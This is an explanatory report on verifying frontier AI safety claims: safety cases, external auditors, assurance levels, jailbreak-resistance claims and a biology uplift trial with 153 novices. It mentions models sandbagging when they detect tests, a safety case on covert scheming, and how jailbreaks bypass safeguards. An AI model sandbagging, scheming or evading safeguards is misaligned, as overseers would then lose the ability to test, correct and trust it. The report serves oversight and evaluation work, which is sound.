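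Two laboratories with this table, the same sealed list and the same grading instructions would run nearly the same test. If the confidence interval included one quarter, they would have neither confirmed nor refuted the claim about the scores, and would need more testers. If they refuted the claim, Anthropic could fairly object that it had never promised a factor of four. The developer should therefore write the wording, or at least agree to it, before anyone starts testing.

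### How a safety case works

If Fable 5 passed, that would show only that it did better than Opus 4.8, not that it is safe. A company needs an argument for why a test result justifies releasing a model, and a safety case sets out that argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. The rail, nuclear power and aviation industries use safety cases today.

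A safety case starts with a top claim, which its writers break down into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together support the top claim. Assumptions are whatever the writers take as given, and defeaters are reasons the argument might fail.

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom worked at UK AISI, wrote their case for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. In simplified form it looks like this:

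- **Top claim:** the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm.
  - The only serious danger is that it helps novices along one particular route to harm. *Evidence:* experts' reading of capability tests.
  - While the safeguards and company policies stay in place, the added harm along that route stays below the limit.
    - Tests do not underestimate how easily novices can get past the safeguards. *Evidence:* skilled testers, well paid for succeeding. *Assumption:* they are at least as good at it as real attackers.
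    - The company corrects any problem within a month, before the harm can exceed the limit. *Evidence:* its policies and a simulation.
  - The safeguards will stay in place.

The company estimates yearly harm with the formula *R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*. Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the average damage when one succeeds, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The added harm is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant. In this model, safeguards reduce harm by making attackers spend time on jailbreaks that they could have spent on the weapon.

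In an invented example, ten people a year each spend 100 days on an attack that would kill 100 people. Without the assistant, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. With an unguarded assistant, the chance would be 1 per cent after 50 days of useful work and 4 per cent after 90. The company's testers find that jailbreaking takes 50 of the 100 days, so attackers have 50 days of useful work left and a 1 per cent chance of success. The assistant therefore adds 10 × 100 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 5 expected deaths a year, which is below the company's limit of 10.

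Now suppose the attackers are more skilled than the testers and lose only 10 days to jailbreaking. Their chance of success is then 4 per cent, and the assistant adds 35 expected deaths a year. The company's arithmetic is correct and it has followed all its policies, but its top claim is false because one assumption about the testers was wrong.

In the published case, "expert assessment" is the only evidence for several of the lowest claims. That is reasonable in a template, but in a real case a critic should look there first. Clymer and colleagues also gave two reasons to expect the model to behave in tests as it does in use. The first was that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. This reason is weaker now, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use. The second,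 that a model is unlikely to have goals that favour helping novices cause mass harm, does not depend on whether models can tell the difference.

The one-month deadline limits where the template applies. When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak using example figures, risk took three months to pass the limit. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if attackers could do large-scale harm within days. The template is therefore better suited to weapons that take months to make than to hacking, the subject of the dispute over Fable 5. Clymer and colleagues also call their model of harm a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious choices can compensate for this uncertainty, but too many would produce false alarms.

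### Nimrod and the search for defeaters

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to an extract from *The Nimrod Review* (2009) published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The review is the standard source on what can go wrong with safety cases.

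The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the manufacturer. Haddon-Cave recounted in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Forty per cent of the risks remained open or badly controlled, including the one that killed the crew. He also found that military safety cases in general argued that a system was safe instead of examining why it might not be. He called them "self-fulfilling prophesies" and wanted to rename them "Risk Cases".

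An AI company that writes a safety case for a model it wants to sell faces the same danger. Even supporters of safety cases, such as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

Bringing in an independent reviewer, the usual remedy, was not enough in the Nimrod case. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, but the inquiry found that neither it nor the ministry had asked "some intelligent questions", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A reviewer therefore needs an explicit instruction to look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. Hawkins would have the argument's writers stop and look for them after each level, before an independent reviewer examines the whole.

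Hawkins distinguishes rebutting challenges, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which show that the evidence offered for a claim doesn't support it. A tester who got Fable 5 to write as much attack code as Opus 4.8 would rebut the claim in the table. Learning that half the testers had given up after an hour would undercut it. The test would then give no reason to believe the claim, although the safeguards might still be excellent.

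In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to show that Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation to do that, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

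The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit but found its top claim incomplete. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they had to choose a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

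The reviewers' most damaging defeater challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They cited two accidents in which nobody had needed to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million.

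Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both it and CrowdStrike were also accidents, so they are little evidence of how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed. But the premise was that such harm could not happen, and CrowdStrike alone refutes it. Without that premise, Gemini's poor results on stealth no longer support the top claim, which then depends entirely on the tests of situational awareness. The reviewers judged that those tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked this awareness in real use.

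The review took six people about four person-months in total. Anthropic would have needed about six full-time reviewers to finish a review of this size in the three weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which a large company can afford. A reviewer with better access might be quicker, because Barrett and colleagues spent part of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published.

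Someone paid to find defeaters will nearly always find some, and an open defeater does not necessarily invalidate a case. The company has to decide which ones matter and explain why it dismisses the rest. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording in writing each defeater's severity, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including or dismissing it, so that a later reviewer can check those reasons.

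### Claims that no finite test can establish

One successful jailbreak would refute the claim "This model cannot be jailbroken", but no number of failed attempts can prove it, because the next one might work. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson similarly said, in a talk described in Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), that searching for hazards can find problems but cannot prove that none exist. Such a claim is a poor condition for release because a developer could never show that the condition had been met. The reported demand for jailbreak-proof safeguards on Fable 5 has this problem.

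Anthropic wrote in its June statement that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any company at present, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It also claimed, and ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* reported, that outside hackers had found none in over 1,000 hours. This claim covers a finite amount of testing, so evidence could show whether it is true. How reassuring it is depends on who the hackers were and how they spent the time. A thousand people with an hour each may mostly try the same well-known tricks, while ten people with a hundred hours each could build something new. Even if no attack succeeds, the testing only sets a statistical limit on how common successful attacks are.

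The word "universal" needs a definition too. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an automatic way of rewriting a question so that the model answers as it would without restrictions. A technique that worked on 95 questions out of 100 might not qualify, though it would still be useful to an attacker. Anthropic's definition is looser and covers any method that bypasses the safeguards "very broadly". Two testers could disagree about whether UK AISI's jailbreak, which worked on some multi-step attacks, counts as universal. They would have less to disagree about if they reported what share of a fixed list of requests the jailbreak unlocked.

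Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very laborious to find, and to catch attacks quickly. Outsiders can fairly ask for a number for each part. They can measure how much of the list a jailbreak unlocks and how many hours testers of a given skill need to find it. To test detection, the company could have someone use a working jailbreak from an ordinary account, without warning the monitoring team, and time how long the team takes to notice and stop it. Clymer and colleagues recommend practice drills for responding to new risks. The acceptable time depends on the harm. A week may be fast enough for a weapon that takes months to build, but it is too slow for attack code that works the same afternoon.

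Claims of danger can be too easy to prove. One demonstration is enough to show that "someone can jailbreak this model," and the claim is probably true of every model on the market. To justify a restriction, a government would have to say which requests the jailbreak gets the model to answer, for whom, and how much that adds to what other models already offer. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anyone with the same code and prompts could check that.

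## Choosing independent testers and giving them access

Once a claim is specific enough to test, someone outside the company has to test it. The company usually decides who the testers are, who pays them, what they may see, how long they have and what they may publish. A bad decision on any of these can make the result nearly worthless before testing begins.

### What developers ask outsiders to do

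The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are large AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how these companies use outsiders to confirm their own work, test the same claim by other methods, or add expertise they lack.

Outsiders can check a company's work by rerunning its tests. This catches coding errors, biased scoring and results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt, but it requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. Outsiders can also review a test's design, such as whether questions about viruses measure the ability to make a weapon or just a good grasp of microbiology. Or they can examine how the company got from the results to its release decision. The forum acknowledges that this last kind of review relies on documents, which describe how a company designed a safeguard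 and may not match how it runs. For example, a reviewer who read only a description of Anthropic's biological classifiers would not have learned that they were off for contractors.

Outside testers provide a stronger check when they choose their own methods than when they rerun the company's tests, because rerunning a flawed test may reproduce the flaw. Their methods may include trying to break the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirming the company's results may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near one might benefit from both approaches. However, the company's own tests usually determine how near the model is.

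Outsiders who add expertise work more like extra staff than checkers of a claim. They design a specialised test or help during a busy period. A system card can truthfully mention outside experts who did only this, so readers need to know whether the outsiders checked the conclusion or helped to produce it.

Practical limits sometimes determine the choice. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst-case danger of its gpt-oss models, rather than run the experiments themselves, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to do so. That is a fair reason, but the published estimate is therefore based on experiments that only OpenAI ran.

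### Private firms and government institutes

METR and the security company Irregular have published reports on OpenAI's GPT-5. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has published one on OpenAI's earlier model o1. Brundage and colleagues want private organisations like these to do most of the auditing while governments set standards and supervise the auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that private auditing stops any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and would gain from this arrangement.

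The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry, which would have to be built from scratch.

CAISSI's recent history complicates that argument. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

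A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre has stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. While the reports stay private, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if anyone changed a finding.

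Government testing can work. UK AISI, a government body, found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. To judge a government tester, readers can check whether it has a stable budget and leadership, whether it publishes results that embarrass its own government, and whether the officials who receive its findings first have a political interest in them.

### Who picks the tester, and who pays

In most cases the developer chooses the testers and gives them access. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money on principle. METR's agreement with Anthropic to test Opus 5.5 was also unpaid. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still suspect that future work or access depends on favourable findings. The concern about access applies to unpaid evaluators too.

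Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron as a warning from financial auditing. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which put the firm in a position to audit work it had helped design. To prevent such conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and that audit firms avoid depending on any one client.

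The last of these rules is hard to follow in such a small industry. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their yearly fees. Even a firm that audited six frontier developers, most of the industry, would exceed that limit. If they paid equal fees and the firm had no other income, each would provide about 17 per cent. The firm could take on other kinds of client, or regulators could set a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues suggest may be necessary.

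Close working relationships can cause the same problem. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator relied on Boeing employees to represent its interests inside the company. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of these employees reported undue pressure from management. Evaluators embedded at AI companies face a similar risk, although the companies do not employ them.

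A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the think tank Fathom, compares several proposals for choosing auditors. Fathom has a stake in the comparison because it promotes a system of government-licensed verifiers. By its account, OpenAI's plan would let developers hire their own auditors, while Anthropic's includes licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient auditors. Fathom says a draft bill in Congress would also have the government license auditors. Pooled funding would be the most direct way to stop auditors from depending on the developers they audit for payment, if someone other than the developer also assigned the work.

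### The White House Accord and the EU code

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess those controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

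Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The first dates came in December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do the following:

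| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |
| No date | Finish an audit |

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. If each company writes its own standards, as the word "internal" suggests, an auditor could confirm that a company meets standards that are far too low. Outsiders would need to see the standards as well as the verdict to learn much from these audits.

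The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but her objection is sound. Her warning signs are also useful to readers of an audit: an auditor that helped to design the controls, or a scope that leaves out the major risks.

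Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. A developer may skip the independent testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risk it has already found acceptable. It may also skip it if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

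Both exceptions are reasonable for a single model but could become a problem over a series of models. A developer that releases small improvements every few weeks could argue each time that the new model resembles the last, much as Anthropic did when it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The search exception will matter most while qualified evaluators are scarce.

### What testers may see

Testers who use the public interface see what customers see. That is the right access for learning whether an ordinary attacker can get past the safeguards, but the work can be frustrating. Brundage and colleagues describe very low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and companies that invalidate earlier results by updating the model halfway through.

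Outside testers need a version of the model without safeguards, like the one developers test themselves, to measure its abilities. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions both with and without safeguards. Comparing the two shows how much danger the safeguards prevent. The comparison may still miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test.

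Testers can find sandbagging more easily if they can see inside the model. Partial access may include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI shared this with several organisations to help them find sandbagging. Full access includes the weights, which let testers study the model's internal activity or train it further to see what a thief could make it do. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outsiders had very little access of this kind.

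Testers need decision records, incident reports and training logs to check whether a company followed its own policy. They also need to interview staff, who may describe a different practice from the one on paper. Records of computing use can also show whether the company trained a model it never mentioned.

Testers' access should depend on the claim they are testing. To test the restated claim about Fable 5 and attack code, outsiders would need the public version of each model and a copy without safeguards for grading the answers, but not the weights. To test a claim that nobody has stolen those weights, they would need security records and staff interviews, and would hardly need to question the model.

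Testers also need access to the system around the model. According to Fathom, OpenAI emphasised in its 29 May 2026 guidance on trustworthy outside evaluations that a model's performance depends on this system, including its tools, memory and computing budget. An outsider who tests the model alone may therefore underestimate what the product can do.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A careless auditor could leak weights or trade secrets, and one who works for several rivals could pass information between them. Privacy law protects some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers and other work that involves secrets. Auditors can work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, and each can be given only part of the material. Contracts can include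 penalties for leaks, and professional bodies can punish members who leak. Testers can also run some tests inside sealed computing environments.

These measures answer most of the security objections to showing an auditor company records. They are less convincing for model weights, because a theft cannot be undone. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a developer refuses access without adequate justification. An independent mediator would settle disputes quickly so that a company could not use them to delay the audit.

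Testers also need to keep their test questions confidential. A developer that can read them could train its next model on them, which would make a later good score mean little. OpenAI offers not to retain testers' data "where needed". Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise never to view, keep or train on such material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive text in their tests to help detect whether a developer has trained a model on them.

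### How long they have, and how much confidence that buys

Outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes get only days. The executive order Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed requirement for CAISI to evaluate models before release because developers could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would be weaker the fewer staff CAISI had.

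Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a quick look from a thorough investigation. The levels grade confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The proposal's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
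|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, with classifiers on or off; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies and safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of internals; sample logs; full safety cases; decision records; staff across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
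| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, and any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

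At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They can report that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks, but not that the model lacks it. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-4, they no longer make that assumption at all. This level is meant for situations like a safety agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

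Anthropic went 11 months without biological classifiers on contractors' exchanges, and an auditor's chance of noticing would have depended on the assurance level. An AAL-1 auditor testing the public model would have found the classifiers working and probably accepted the company's word about the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would have caught the gap only if it happened to sample the contractors' system. An AAL-3 auditor, monitoring every deployment, should have noticed within days or weeks. The underlying mistake is judging a whole company by the part that someone examined, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

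They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might be, for example, companies that had released a system within three months of the best in the past year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They hoped that heavy investment might make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible in 2027.

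Current audits are mostly at or below AAL-1, the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 were short even for AAL-1, and the government's 30 days would be enough for AAL-1 but not AAL-2. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so CAISSI's whole yearly budget would cover at most ten, with nothing left for its other work.

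The pace of releases makes AAL-2 even harder. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so an audit of Mythos 5.1 lasting several months would have finished after the model was out of date. Auditors could instead examine things that change slowly, such as a company's security and decision-making, once or twice a year, run shorter checks at each release, and monitor the product automatically in between. Brundage and colleagues propose roughly this. The release checks would still be rushed, but the auditors would already know the company.

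### What testers may publish

OpenAI can control what its outside assessors publish even after it releases a model. Under its contract terms, a version of a model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it by the planned publication date. A tester may therefore still not be free to describe what a version of GPT-5 without safeguards did, even though GPT-5 has been released. The contract terms are also confidential, although OpenAI has published excerpts.

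Several assessors have published detailed reports after OpenAI reviewed them. But readers of an approved report cannot know what the company removed, or whether another tester gave up on publishing. METR agreed to let Anthropic edit its summary for Opus 5.5, so readers of that summary face the same uncertainty. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, according to Brundage and colleagues, so readers cannot check the testers' expertise or conflicts of interest.

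Brundage and colleagues want the audit record to include the company's objections and the auditor's response, so that readers can judge the company's influence on the audit. The report should state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, and the level of assurance. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, and the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. An auditor who had read both versions could also vouch that the redactions were reasonable.

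Governments also keep information about model reviews secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what a review involves, even when a company reports that its model has had one.

Independent researchers without a contract are not bound by these publication rules, but they face other risks. Someone who tries to jailbreak a public model may be breaking the developer's terms of use, and may look just like an attacker to a monitoring system. The developer could close their account or sue them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, which are legal or contractual protections for people who test in good faith. A developer's own promise is quicker to arrange than a law but less dependable,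 because the developer can withdraw it and it does not bind prosecutors.

A protection that is too broad would help an attacker who claimed to be a researcher, or excuse an auditor whose carelessness caused harm. Brundage and colleagues would limit protection to people who follow established good practice. A researcher who found a jailbreak, for example, could be expected to tell the developer first, withhold the working prompts until the developer has had time to respond, and leave other users' data alone. The rules would also need to limit how long a developer can delay publication. Otherwise, it would have the same control over independent researchers as it has over the testers it hires.

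## Testing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them

A capability test measures how much harm a model could help someone do, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the product on sale. News reports easily confuse the two. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose builders had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models solved it. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and it warned that the results do not reflect the models as the public gets them. The test is strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of whether an ordinary attacker could get them to do it.

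### What a sound capability test needs

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want to do, what they already have and which step is likely to stop them. In biology, people disagree about which step that is. Many think beginners would fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from working in a laboratory. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, a company cannot assume that beginners' inexperience makes its model harmless, and someone has to test this by watching beginners do the work.

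The test task should resemble the dangerous one without being dangerous itself, and it has to be the right difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test can be so easy that it gives no useful warning, or so hard that it misses dangers already within reach. It also says that hacking exercises with a planted solution may measure skill at puzzles. UK AISI avoided that problem with Zero Energy by not planting a solution.

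Elicitation is the effort testers make, with prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out a model's full ability. It can greatly change a test's result. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning common DNA-assembly experiments, GPT-6 Astra passed 27 per cent of the protocol-writing tasks. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once, or 72 per cent. Which figure matters depends on the attacker, because an expert could pick out a good plan among ten but a novice might not recognise it.

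Feedback can make as much difference as extra attempts. *ABC-Bench* (2026) had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot. In simulation, the model had software to check its work but did not always use it. In a real laboratory, people ran the instructions and showed the model each error message until none remained. All three laboratory experiments then worked, a higher success rate than in simulation, so the simulated scores alone would have led readers to underestimate the model.

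The comparison group determines what a result means. Comparing people who use AI with people who have only the internet measures uplift over the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Reflection's model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, which measures marginal risk, the risk that releasing Beam would add. That added risk could be zero even if both models were dangerous, so the comparison can support a claim about releasing Beam but not a claim that Beam is harmless.

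Testers should decide how they will analyse the results before seeing them. A team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes will on average find one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent level, even if there is no real effect on any of them. Testers should also decide in advance how to treat people who drop out. Reflection excluded a participant who did not finish, and in a small trial one person can affect the result. Counting dropouts as failures is safer, because poor help may be the reason they gave up.

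Finally, someone has to grade the work, preferably without knowing which group produced it. Grading a written plan takes more judgement than taking a measurement such as the number of living cells in a dish, so Reflection's graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. No one tried the plans in a laboratory, and a plan can contain all 14 elements and still fail. Automated graders are cheaper than experts, but Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that they needed a more rigorous study of the accuracy of the one they had developed.

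### The trial with 153 novices

The largest published laboratory trial of uplift ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial tested the models' capabilities but not the safeguards around them.

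Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

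Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

People with AI did better at some of the intermediate work. About 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

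The trial was unusually careful. The staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them, and the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures. After the work had ended, the researchers lowered the standard for producing virus to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made that change before they knew who was in which group, and they reported it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models under test, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

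### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A trial can fail to find an effect because there is none or because the trial is too small. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the success rates in the two groups, *p*₁ and *p*₂. A standard approximation for the number in each group is:

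*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the difference between the rates is squared, the number of people needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

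If 5 per cent of novices succeed without AI and 20 per cent with it, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0225, or about 72 people per group. A slightly more exact version gives about 75. If AI raises the rate only from 5 to 10 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 per group. A trial the size of Hong's can therefore reliably detect a fourfold rise from 5 per cent, but detecting a doubling would have required more than five times as many people.

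The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect the effect they expected. They thought about 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference nine times in ten. But the work was much harder than they had expected, and so few people in either group succeeded that there was little to compare.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had also underestimated how hard the work would be for the participants. They predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The trial is good evidence against the second figure, since the true rate with AI is probably between 2 and 13 per cent by the method that Hong and colleagues used for single groups. However, the predictions also imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, and that ratio is within the trial's confidence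 interval, so the trial did not settle whether the forecasters were wrong about how much AI helps.

Both numbers matter to a government. It is reassuring that few novices managed the work, with or without AI. But if thousands of people tried, doubling even a low success rate would produce many more successes. Laboratory uplift also does not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

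Most other trials have been far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. If four people use AI and four do not, the result reaches the usual standard of statistical significance only if everyone in one group succeeds and everyone in the other fails. A finding of "no evidence of uplift" from such a study is therefore very weak evidence that the AI gives no uplift.

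### What the trial can and cannot show about newer models

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it cannot show whether the models of late 2026 would. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have since released several newer generations of models.

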